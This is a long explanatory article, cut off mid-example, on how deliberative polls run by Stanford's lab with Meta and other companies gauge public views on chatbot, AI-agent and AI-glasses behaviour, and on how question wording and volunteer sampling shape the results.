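# Deliberative polling on how AI systems should behave

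## What a deliberative poll is and why it is used on AI behavior

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of the public twice. Between the surveys, participants read about the issue, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, proposed the method in 1988. Organizers have used it in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the news site Democracy Technologies. Most of those polls dealt with public policy. Meta began running deliberative polls with the lab in 2022, and since 2023 its polls have covered how AI systems should behave. They have asked what a chatbot may do with a user's old conversations, when an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks such as bookings or payments) must stop and ask permission, and whether glasses with a built-in AI assistant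 may start recording on their own. In 2025 Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for a poll on agents.

The companies describe the results as the informed wishes of the public. Skeptics reply that whoever chooses the questions and writes the reading material largely determines the results. To judge who is right, readers need to know what Fishkin wanted the polls to achieve and what participants do in them.

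### What Fishkin wanted to find out

An ordinary poll reports the opinions people have, but on many issues they have hardly any. Studying an issue takes time, and one citizen's opinion among millions changes almost nothing, so it is reasonable to stay uninformed. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, gives it as the problem behind Fishkin's proposal, which he published in the *Atlantic Monthly* in August 1988. He first had American presidential campaigns in mind. Time complained in *Public Opinion* that slogans and 30-second television spots in these campaigns had cut candidates off from voters.

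Fishkin and Luskin (2005) describe how primaries, referendums and opinion polls have each given ordinary citizens a more direct say, but have also shifted influence from people who had deliberated to people who mostly had not. A deliberative poll is meant to give ordinary citizens a say and have them deliberate first. Random selection gives every citizen the same chance of taking part, and participants read about the issue, discuss it and hear from experts.

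The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester on 15 April 1994, when 301 people from a national British sample met to discuss rising crime, as Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe in *Considered Opinions*. Fishkin writes in The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Poll Aims to Create an 'Authentic Public Voice'* that participants stayed tough on crime but came to see how little prisons could do about it, and wanted first-time offenders treated differently. The best-known early case is from Texas, where electric utilities held eight such polls in the late 1990s. According to McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*, the average share of participants willing to pay more on their bills for wind and solar power rose from about 50 to 84 percent, and the state went from last in the country in wind power in 1996 to first in 2007. The polls are unlikely to account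 for all of that rise, but the utilities filed the results with the resource plans they drew up under a state planning process, so the results could inform planning decisions. The polls on AI behavior have no comparable process.

According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, the changes in the second survey represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance to become more informed and more engaged. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that this is a claim about a hypothetical public. Nobody outside the sample has done the reading, so a company that adopts the rule its participants preferred may find that its customers dislike it. The gap between informed and uninformed opinion is the whole reason for holding a deliberative poll, but it also makes the poll a poor forecast of how customers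 will react.

### Why a company would ask the public

In October 2023, a small group on a video call discussed a proposal that informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships. According to a Democracy Technologies reporter who observed the call, one participant saw no problem with this and cited the film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy, then reflected that it might do less harm than prostitution. An engineer could not have settled this disagreement by correcting a mistake. Research can establish how many users grow attached to a chatbot and whether they end up lonelier, but people would still have to judge how much loneliness would justify overruling an adult who wants the relationship.

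Many rules for AI systems depend partly on value judgments. Engineers can measure how much a chatbot's answers improve when it draws on a user's past conversations or online activity, but that doesn't settle whether the improvement is worth the loss of privacy. Whether a chatbot that sounds human must disclose that it is a machine depends partly on how bad it is to mislead someone who is enjoying the conversation. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI, advised the 2025 poll on agents. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* lists convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight as values that conflict when it comes to agents, and adds that companies are already releasing agents, so somebody is making these choices by default.

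In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) is troubled by who decides how AI systems should behave. Austin quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the world should accept some bad things happening in exchange for the technology's benefits and for people's agency, and remarks that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The complaint is fair whatever one thinks of the trade-off, because expertise in machine learning gives an executive no special authority to decide how much harm other people should put up with.

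Meta's stated reasons are milder. Clegg (2023), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that with so much hyperbole about AI, technology companies needed new ways to bring people into the process. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer described the public's answers as a complement to what Meta hears from experts, academics and other stakeholders. In its public list of these events, which it calls Community Forums, Meta says a suitable topic has to matter to society, involve hard tradeoffs, and bear on a category of governance questions instead of a single product.

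There is also a commercial reason for these polls. People will not give an agent their bank details unless they trust it, so a poll that identifies the safeguards they would want is useful market research. The lab is open about this connection. It called its July 2026 meeting with industry *Understanding AI Adoption*, and trust was the first theme in its call for papers. The sponsor, the organization that commissions or pays for a poll, therefore has a stake in the results, though this does not make the participants' answers wrong.

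### One poll from start to finish

The American half of Meta's November 2025 Community Forum on AI glasses is a convenient example because the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the full results. The organizers recruited a sample of 319 people from the United States population and a separate control group.

Everyone first took the same survey. In its main part, they rated proposals about how an AI system should behave or who should set its rules, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal was that AI glasses should process the wearer's surroundings all the time and determine automatically when to record. Another was that the glasses should record only when the wearer tells them to.

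The participants, but not the control group, then received briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee of outside experts. The materials explained what AI glasses are, what people use them for and where the technology falls short, and gave arguments for and against each proposal. Briefing materials can be long (those for the 2023 poll on chatbots ran to 50 pages), so the organizers also showed video versions. For the poll on glasses, they added a chatbot that answered questions using only the briefing materials. Of the American participants, 56.5 percent used it.

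Participants then met in small groups on a video platform. Meta says the groups usually have eight to ten people. Software, rather than a human moderator, manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who have said nothing, intervenes when someone is uncivil, and moves the group from one proposal to the next. Toward the end of a session, each group writes questions for the experts, and a panel then answers them in front of all the participants. The groups then move on to the next part of the agenda. The 2023 poll had two rounds of about three hours each, so a participant spent roughly six hours on the topic in addition to the reading.

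Finally, the participants took the survey again on their own. So did the control group, which had received no materials and held no discussions. If a scandal about secret filming had broken that month, it would have changed opinions in both groups, and the control group's shift would have shown how much of the participants' shift came from the news rather than the deliberation.

### What comes out

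A deliberative poll produces distributions of opinion from before and after deliberation, which show changes that an average does not. On the proposal that glasses should decide for themselves when to record, the average rating among Americans fell from 3.1 to 2.4. Opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent, while support fell only from 18.2 to 16.0 percent. Most of the rise in opposition therefore corresponds to a drop in the share of people who placed themselves in the middle (from 13.8 to 7.4 percent) or gave no opinion (from 13.3 to 3.9 percent).

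A deliberative poll does not produce a decision. The small groups do not vote on the proposals or draft a joint statement, and participants rate each proposal separately, so they can support proposals that conflict. In the Indian half of the same forum, which had 261 participants, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that after deliberating, 71.4 percent agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, and 74.1 percent agreed that governments should decide. These figures add up to 145.5 percent, so at least 45 percent of the participants must have supported both. They may have wanted the government to set outer limits and individuals to choose within them, or they may not have noticed the tension. The results fit either explanation, so a product team that has to write one rule must decide for itself how to interpret them.

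Participants also cannot answer with a proposal of their own. Revel, who works at Meta, and Pénigaud sum up the method as reflective opinions on constrained options. The discussion transcripts record ideas that were not on the survey, but the poll does not measure how many participants support them. This limit supports the skeptics' objection, because the poll only reports considered opinions on the questions the organizers chose to ask.

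### Other ways of asking

An ordinary poll also offers fixed options, but to people who have had no time to think about them. It is cheap and quick, and for some purposes it is better. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a survey in which half of the voters said AI was moving too fast. Another survey, which Austin cites, found that 57 percent of Americans favored immediate federal regulation. A politician facing an election needs such figures because people will vote based on the opinions they have now. Ordinary polls help much less in deciding whether an agent should ask before every payment or only before large ones. Of the American participants in the poll on glasses, 57.9 percent spent no time using AI tools for work or school. Many people asked about the details of agent design without preparation would make up an answer on the spot.

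In a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected residents meets for days or weeks and writes recommendations together. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends, or about 25 hours each, on how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Unlike poll respondents, assembly members can reject the question as posed and write a better one, and they have to resolve contradictions like the one in the Indian ratings. But an assembly is too small to reliably show what percentage of the public would agree with it. With a simple random sample of 40, the margin of error on a percentage near 50% is about 15 points either way, compared with under 6 points for a sample of 319.

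An assembly therefore suits a question where the options are still open and some authority has promised to respond to the text the assembly produces. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for an assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop, independent of both the companies and national governments. An assembly seems right for this because the pace of AI is a question about what to do next, and a list of ten statements drawn up beforehand would settle too much of it.

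Online tools such as Polis and Remesh let the public supply the options. Participants write short statements and vote on statements that others have written. The software uses the votes to estimate who tends to agree with whom, and picks out statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Thousands can take part, but as Revel and Pénigaud note, most of these tools hardly prompt anyone to reconsider. They work best early on, when a company does not yet know what worries people. Findings from one public consultation can also inform another. Before the 2025 poll on agents, the Collective Intelligence Project asked more than a thousand people online about trust and delegation and passed the findings to the poll's organizers, as it reports in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*.

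The newest alternative is to have AI systems deliberate. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that each represent one person's views in a discussion of AI policy. Such agents could deliberate about confidential information that a company would never show to the several hundred members of the public in a deliberative poll. Yet most of the 746 people in the study preferred taking part themselves. Agents also had more influence when they were told to be wordier or less cooperative. Prabhu recommends using the method to amplify human input, not to replace it.

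A deliberative poll falls between these. It makes sense when the options are known, the public has not yet had reason to think about them, the decision-maker wants to know how opinion divides, and the decision can wait. Participants discussed AI glasses in November 2025, and the report came out in June 2026. The results on chatbots took about as long. By the time results are published, a company may have replaced the product participants discussed, which is one reason the proposals tend to concern principles rather than particular features.

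### The polls so far

The lab and its partners have held six polls in this line of work. The first was about bullying in the metaverse (Meta's name for shared virtual-reality spaces), not AI, but it established the partnership and the online format. The figures for it come from the Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. The lab organized the October 2025 poll on AI policies around a Colorado law. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, that law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, for instance in housing or health care, but not generative AI.

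| Date | Poll | Countries | Participants | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Meta Community Forum on the metaverse | 32 countries | over 6,300 | What to do about bullying and harassment in virtual spaces |
| October 2023 | Meta Community Forum on chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide how chatbots deal with users |
| October 2024 | Meta Community Forum on AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How agents should personalize their help and interact with users |
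| October 2025 | Stanford poll on AI policies | United States | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | How to regulate algorithms that make decisions about people |
| November 2025 | Industry-Wide Forum | India, United States | 503 | How people should use AI agents, and where agents are most valuable |
| November 2025 | Meta Community Forum on AI glasses | India, United States | 319 in the United States, 261 in India | What privacy to expect, and who should set the rules |

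For the glasses, Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* gives rounder numbers, 300 Americans and 250 Indians, but the table uses the figures in the lab's two reports. The samples for individual countries are much smaller than the totals, averaging fewer than 400 of the 1,545 people in 2023 and fewer than 180 of the 887 in 2024.

In *People Shaping AI*, Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. It should have taken place by now, but it is unclear whether it has. Neither Meta's list of forums, last updated in June 2026, nor the lab's page for its July symposium includes it, but both pages date from before the autumn, when all five of the AI polls in the table took place.

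## Choosing the questions and wording the proposals

The 2023 poll on chatbots started from the question of what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. Nobody can answer that on a scale from 0 to 10, so the organizers turned it into statements that people could rate. Before any participant spoke, the choice of statements had already determined much of what the poll could find.

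### From one question to 38 proposals

The organizers first split the question into two themes, one for each day of the event. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that designed the forum for Meta, describes the themes as how chatbots should offer guidance, and how they should interact with people and help them interact with others. The themes covered a dozen narrower questions, such as which sources a chatbot should use or whether it should respond to emotional cues, and each question had a handful of proposals. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) counts 38 proposals in total, but 36 elsewhere in the report.

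One of the original concerns was how far a chatbot should tailor its answers to the user. The organizers narrowed this to two kinds of data, past conversations and online activity. For past conversations, they wrote three proposals that differ only in their conditions. The chatbot may use the conversations even if the user is not informed, if the user is informed, or if the user is informed and can also access and delete the history. In all three, the stated purpose is "to offer the best user experience." The briefing materials also included arguments against each proposal, but the wording participants rated included a benefit and no drawback. A wording such as "Chatbots should store users' conversations and use them to shape later answers" describes much the same practice but would probably have won less support.

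Participants rated most of the proposals separately, on a scale with 5 as the midpoint. On how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, they instead picked one of four answers, and on two other questions they placed themselves on a scale with an opposing position at each end. These exceptions show how the same people answer when the format makes them choose.

### Who chose, and what they left off

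Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford team chose the topics together, according to Democracy Technologies. Meta also selected the four countries. According to Chang and colleagues, the advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. This provided a check on how the poll presented the topics, but not on which topics it covered. The 2025 poll on agents also began with questions from industry. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that the companies would gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering, and listed better "product market fit" among the benefits.

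There is a decent argument for letting companies choose the questions, because they know which decisions are still open. A poll on something a company will never change wastes a weekend of several hundred participants' time. Public bodies also rarely approach deliberation as neutral parties, according to Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies interviewed by Democracy Technologies. She said they set limits on it before selecting any experts or participants.

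A sponsor is most likely to leave out the options that would most harm its interests. None of the 2023 proposals addressed whether companies should offer a particular kind of chatbot at all, or who should make the rules. One proposal was that users "should be allowed" to interact with chatbots as they desire within the law, but it did not specify who would allow this. The guiding questions of the later polls also assume a good deal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants in 2024 discussed how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences," which presupposes that agents should be proactive. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists that year's questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who would rather not have agents can give every proposal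 a low rating, but the results cannot distinguish this person from an enthusiast who dislikes the particular proposals.

Public bodies have drawn the same boundary. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, observed a European Commission panel in which 150 citizens discussed what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds." The question left out whether to develop virtual worlds at all. Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel served to build support for existing policy. They have good evidence that the question narrowed the discussion, but weaker evidence that a wider question would have produced tougher recommendations. The other panel they studied, a Belgian one on AI in 2024, also took the technology's development for granted,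 so they had no panel with a wider question for comparison, and the citizens may have liked the technology.

Revel and Pénigaud report a more general criticism from sociology, that public opinion is partly an artifact of polls, because pollsters demand answers to questions they could have framed differently. This criticism applies to every survey, so it is more useful to treat the results as conditional on the agenda than to reject them. The 2023 figures show how people want a company's chatbots to behave, assuming that the chatbots exist and that the company decides.

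A sponsor can widen the agenda. In the 2025 poll on glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked whether individuals, companies, governments or the AI assistant should decide how people use the glasses, and whether there should be any rules. These proposals concern what wearers may do, which is a more comfortable subject for Meta than who should decide how it designs the glasses. The agenda can also come from somebody else, as it did when the lab used the Colorado law for its October 2025 poll. Legislators had already chosen the topics, and no company could drop an awkward one.

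### The romance proposals

Three of the 2023 proposals dealt with romantic relationships between users and chatbots. Chang and colleagues report how many participants favored each one after deliberating. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Percentage in favor after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship only: train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 78.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 |
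| Any lawful use: let users interact in any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 63.7 | 47.3 | 47.5 | 41.8 |
| Romance allowed: let informed users use chatbots in any way they like, including romance | 37.7 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Minimum who favored both "friendship only" and "any lawful use" | 41.9 | 25.1 | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| Minimum who favored both "friendship only" and "romance allowed" | 15.9 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 |

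In the United States, 72.8 percent favored "friendship only" and 41.8 percent favored "any lawful use." Even if all of the 27.2 percent who did not favor "friendship only" favored "any lawful use," at least 14.6 percent must have favored both. This minimum equals the sum of the two support figures minus 100. For Brazil, 78.2 plus 63.7 minus 100 gives a minimum of 41.9 percent. The true overlap could be as large as the smaller group, which is 41.8 percent in the United States and 63.7 percent in Brazil.

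If the survey had included only one of these proposals, a company's conclusion would have depended on which one. With "friendship only," it would have concluded that it should block romance everywhere, since even in the United States supporters outnumbered opponents by more than five to one. With "any lawful use," it would have found Americans divided (41.8 percent in favor, 37.4 percent opposed) and left the matter to users. In Brazil, where 63.7 percent favored that proposal and 22.7 percent opposed it, the result would have looked like a mandate to permit romance, even though the same Brazilians supported "friendship only" that same weekend.

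A person could support both "friendship only" and "any lawful use," because the first is about how a company trains its chatbot and the second is about what users may do. They could want a cautious default without wanting to stop adults from getting around it. People also tend to endorse freedom in general but object to particular uses of it. Responses to the "romance allowed" proposal suggest that this happened here. Support in Brazil was 26 points lower for this proposal, which names romance, than for "any lawful use," even though it added that users would be informed, which should have raised support. The Behavioural Insights Team, which analyzed a sample of the discussions, found that Brazilian and Spanish participants felt strongly against romance with chatbots. The proposals that name romance are therefore better evidence for a rule about it. In responses to those proposals, however,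 Brazilians were less united than the team's description implies, with 37.7 percent in favor of allowing romance and 45.7 percent opposed.

Favoring both "friendship only" and "romance allowed" is harder to explain, and some participants still did so after deliberation. The minimum overlap before deliberation was 10.1 percent in Brazil, 4.7 percent in the United States, 3.4 percent in Germany and zero in Spain. Afterward it was higher in all four countries, though the true overlap may not have grown, since these are minimums. The lab has each participant's ratings of both proposals, so it could settle this by publishing a cross-tabulation.

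### What "if the user is informed" measures

Many of the 2023 proposals had a rider, a clause adding a condition to the main statement. Chang and colleagues' figures show how much these riders mattered.

| Percentage in favor after deliberation | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 23.6 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
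| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 63.4 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 51.7 |
| Use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 30.2 | 24.7 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| Use past conversations, if the user is informed | 77.6 | 74.4 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| Use past conversations, if the user is informed and can access and delete them | 83.4 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| Use online activity (no rider) | 65.0 | 32.1 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
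| Use online activity, with the user's permission | 83.2 | 58.4 | 79.6 | 70.6 |

Among Germans, the clause about informing the user moved support for the most humanlike design by 43 points. Part of this must be a real preference, because people dislike being deceived into thinking a machine is a person. But unlike a plain description, "even if the user is not informed" also draws attention to a worst case that people may not have been thinking of. Survey researchers know this effect well. The Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68 percent of Americans favored military action to remove Saddam Hussein, but only 43 percent did when the question added "even if" American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

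The 2023 survey also asked about humanlike design without an added clause, and 39.6 percent of Germans favored the humanlike side. That is about 25 points above the version without notice and 18 points below the version with it. In the other three countries, too, the result with the unfavorable clause was further from the plain question's result than the result with the favorable clause was. The comparison is rough, because the plain question used a two-ended scale and did not say "as humanlike as possible." Still, it suggests that answers to both versions reflect people's views of humanlike design combined with the added clause, rather than of humanlike chatbots as such.

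The packages also hide a disagreement about what counts as informing someone. A company could inform users with a line in its terms of service, a notice at registration or a reminder every few messages, and all three would satisfy the wording. When asked how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot, 39 percent of Americans chose once, at registration. Over half wanted more than that, with 37 percent choosing periodic reminders and 19 percent a reminder with every answer. If a company treated the 51.7 percent support for humanlike chatbots "if the user is informed" as approval for a notice at registration, it would be counting people who may have had something much more intrusive in mind.

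Chang and colleagues interpret the results on humanlike design as evidence that user consent is important. That goes too far, because informing users about something is different from getting their agreement. The proposal on online activity did mention permission, but the proposals on past conversations and humanlike design mentioned only informing users, and informed users can often do nothing except stop using the product.

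Some proposals included a condition but were not also tested without it. Participants rated whether chatbots should use "conversational tactics" to get users to express their deepest thoughts and feelings, only if the user is informed, and 56.4 percent of Americans were in favor. Nobody can tell how much of this support was for the tactics and how much was for informing the user. The proposal also said the purpose was to offer the user the greatest potential support, which makes it even harder to oppose.

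Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a recurring theme of Meta's forums: people accept various uses of chatbots as long as they are properly informed. The data partly support this, but the organizers had written that condition into the proposals. Participants could raise other conditions in the small groups, but the ratings did not capture them. Participants also rejected some proposals that included the condition, which is some evidence that they considered each proposal as a whole. Even with users informed, romance fell short of a majority in all four countries, and only 41.9 percent of Germans would let all chatbots give answers that some people might find offensive.

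### Agreeing, bundling and choosing

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Some agree out of politeness, and others because it takes less effort to think of a reason a statement might be true than to look for objections. Schuman and Presser demonstrated this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60 percent of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a comparable group given the reverse statement, about 57 percent agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Without acquiescence, the two figures would have added up to at most 100 percent.

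A deliberative poll should suffer less from acquiescence than an ordinary one, since participants have spent hours hearing objections. But they also face several dozen statements in a row, twice, and tired people take shortcuts. Acquiescence cannot explain the clearest results, such as the 79.3 percent of Germans who opposed humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user. It matters more for proposals with 50 or 60 percent support, where a few points of automatic agreement could turn a minority into a majority.

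Another problem is the double-barreled item, which asks about two things but allows only one answer. Pew's guide warns against asking how much confidence people have in a president to handle domestic and foreign policy, since they may trust him with only one. The 2023 survey had several such items. One said that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default," though a chatbot can be predictable and still offensive. "Friendship only" is also double-barreled, though less obviously, because it accepts friendly companionship and rules out romance. Participants who thought chatbots should not be companions at all had to either oppose the strictest proposal available or support friendships they objected to. The 72.8 percent of Americans who favored the proposal were therefore not necessarily endorsing AI friends.

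Rating proposals separately also lets people avoid choosing between them. In 2023, participants separately rated proposals that chatbots get their information "primarily" from globally recognized sources, such as the World Health Organization, and "primarily" from the user's national organizations. In Brazil, 77 percent favored the first and 69 percent the second, so at least 46 percent favored both. In the glasses poll, 80.4 percent of American participants wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people use the glasses there, but 49.4 percent also wanted individuals to decide, 36.0 percent governments, 34.1 percent companies and 18.7 percent the AI assistant. On average, participants supported about 2.2 of the five options.

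Ranking the options would force people to set priorities. Alwin and Krosnick compared ranking with rating in *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (1985), using the qualities that parents want in their children. The two methods put the qualities in a similar order of importance overall, but differed on how the qualities were related to each other. Ratings may therefore be enough if a company only wants to know which safeguard the public values most, but they are a poor guide to which safeguard people would give up to keep another.

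Forced choices also distort results. The 2023 survey used both formats to ask whether people may use a chatbot to help them conduct relationships with other humans. When rated separately, the proposal to allow this only if the other person knows had 54.4 percent support in Spain. On a scale running from "even if the other person does not know" to "only if the other person knows," 71.1 percent of Spaniards were on the side of disclosure. The extra support probably includes people who disliked the whole idea, since 23.4 percent had opposed it even with disclosure and the scale had no option for rejecting it altogether. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Meta's 2022 assemblies on climate misinformation ended in a vote on a limited set of options. The result of such a vote is easier to act on than a list of ratings, but it depends even more on who chose the options.

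### Checks to run before fielding

A designer can find most of these problems cheaply by first trying the survey on about a hundred people. Randomly assigning participants in the poll itself to different wordings is a stronger test, which a later section covers.

For each important proposal, the designer can write a reversed item and give it to half of the pilot group. The reverse of "friendship only" might be that chatbots should be able to have romantic conversations with adults who want them. If 73 percent favor the original and 40 percent favor the reverse, the total of 113 percent suggests that acquiescence, or a difference in what the two sentences bring to mind, is adding to the support. Stating the opposite position is better than inserting a "not," which people skimming a long survey easily miss.

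With paired opposites, each person sees both positions and chooses between them. The pair needs a third answer for people who reject both, or it will repeat the problem with the scale on relationships. Keeping the separate ratings is also useful, because the designer can then count how many people in the pilot favor both sides. If more than a few percent do, the designer should ask some of them why. They may have a sensible distinction in mind, such as a cautious default that adults can switch off, which should then be added to the survey as a separate proposal.

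A proposal with a rider such as "if the user is informed" should also have a version without it, and the rider should name the actual practice, for example "if the chatbot says at registration that it is not human." The extra versions make the survey longer, so the designer will have to cut other proposals, but twenty proposals that a product team can interpret are better than forty that it can't.

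None of this helps with a proposal that nobody thought to write. To find such proposals, the organizers have to let the public nominate them before the agenda is fixed. The poll on agents partly did this by drawing on the Collective Intelligence Project's online consultations, but the organizers still decided what to take from them. A stronger method would be to ask a separate random sample what a chatbot should never do and who should have the power to stop it, reserve perhaps five places on the survey for the most widely supported answers, and publish the full list with the reasons for leaving the others out. A random sample is better than an open website because an organized group could fill the website's list. The organizers would still have some influence, since somebody has to edit nominations that are vague or impossible to carry out, but the sponsor would have to refuse publicly if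 it didn't want to include a widely supported question, such as whether a product should exist.

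## Recruiting a sample that stands for the public

Even with a perfectly fair list of proposals, a deliberative poll reveals little about the public unless its participants resemble the public. Any claim about what the whole public would think after deliberating depends on what *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls "a good sample." Chang and colleagues call the participants in the 2023 poll on chatbots "highly representative" of the four countries and say the results generalize to each country's population. They published enough detail to test this claim, and in the United States it fails on whether people had ever used a chatbot, which is probably the characteristic that matters most in a poll about chatbots.

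### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, researchers choose people to approach at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center, for example, recruits the panel for its American surveys by drawing residential addresses at random. Researchers can also stratify the sample by dividing the population into groups, such as regions or age bands, and drawing at random within each. This prevents a group from being underrepresented in the draw by chance, but it doesn't correct for people who decline to take part.

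People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, often after seeing an advertisement or a website that offers rewards for taking surveys. YouGov, the polling firm that recruited the 2023 participants, runs opt-in panels with millions of members in many countries. Nobody knows how likely a given citizen is to join one, though the chance is close to zero for someone who never goes online.

In 2021, Pew Research Center compared three random panels and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks from official sources, on topics such as voting, health and work. After identical weighting, the random panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8 (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). *Establishing the accuracy of online panels for survey research* compared 18 opt-in panels with random samples and also found that weighting did not eliminate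 the differences.

Pew traced much of the opt-in error to bogus respondents, who say yes to almost anything. A deliberative poll has a good defense against them, because someone clicking through surveys for the reward is unlikely to spend six hours on a video call. The control group lacks this defense, since its members only fill in two surveys. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) cites a test of several panels that found signs of AI bots in 6 to 19.6 percent of cases, and in 41 percent in one panel. It also quotes YouGov admitting that a 2024 survey on churchgoing included fraudulent respondents because YouGov had not applied its checks properly. Anyone running a poll now should ask the recruiting firm how it verified the control group.

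Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Many of the people invited never join, and all three of Pew's random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because politically engaged people are more willing to join. The opt-in samples were within 3 points. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random sampling is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for a firm that sells both kinds of sample, but they are right that the label alone is not enough to judge a sample. Still, the random panels' average error in Pew's comparison was less than half that of the opt-in samples. The 2023 poll also relied on volunteers twice, first to join the panel and then to join the discussions.

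### From 16,344 interviews to 1,545 participants

YouGov interviewed about 4,000 panel members in each country for a baseline survey. It asked all of them whether they were interested in a series of online discussions and would share their email addresses with Stanford. The organizers invited most of those who agreed and assigned the rest to the control group.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
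|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to deliberate | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Took part, as % of invited | 31.7 | 40.0 | 44.0 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| Took part, as % of interviewed | 8.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| Assigned to control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
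| Control group members who finished | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
| Finished, as % of assigned | 76.7 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 61.2 | 73.8 |

Two-thirds of the people interviewed were not interested, and about three in five of those invited did not become participants. The second group includes people who never came and any who left partway, because the recruitment figures count only those who completed the final survey. Different people may drop out at each stage. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest (38 percent) but the least likely to take part once invited, while Germans were the least likely to express interest (30 percent). Even the 9.5 percent overall rate overstates participation, since it leaves out everyone who never joined a YouGov panel or ignored the baseline survey.

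The organizers aimed for 200 participants per country and got nearly twice that. But the participants were volunteers, and having more of them does not by itself make the sample representative of the public.

The control group cannot show how the volunteers differ from the public, because its members had also said they were interested. Chang and colleagues compare the two groups' opinions before deliberation and treat the similarity as a check on "attitudinal representativeness." The comparison helps measure opinion change, but two groups of volunteers can resemble each other while both differ from the public.

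A better comparison is with the 10,868 people who took the baseline survey but were not interested in the discussions. That survey seems to have included the proposals, so the lab probably already has their ratings. If interested and uninterested people gave similar ratings, the claim that the results generalize would be much more convincing. The lab could publish this comparison without interviewing anyone else.

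### What matching and weighting can correct

To make volunteers resemble the population, YouGov first builds a sampling frame, a list of people with the right mix of characteristics. For the United States, it drew a stratified sample from the Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey. It then matches panel members to the frame. In a survey of Californians for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), YouGov interviewed 1,510 adults and matched them down to 1,500 on gender, age, race and education. The people who answer the questions are volunteers who share some characteristics with the people randomly drawn from the census data.

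Weighting then corrects the remaining imbalances by counting some participants as more than one person and others as less than one. YouGov used a method called raking, which adjusts one characteristic at a time. Suppose a sample of 100 has 40 women with degrees, 20 women without, 20 men with degrees and 20 men without. In the population, half the people are women and 40 percent have a degree.

1. Raking might start with gender. Each of the 60 women counts as 0.83 of a person (50 divided by 60) and each of the 40 men as 1.25.
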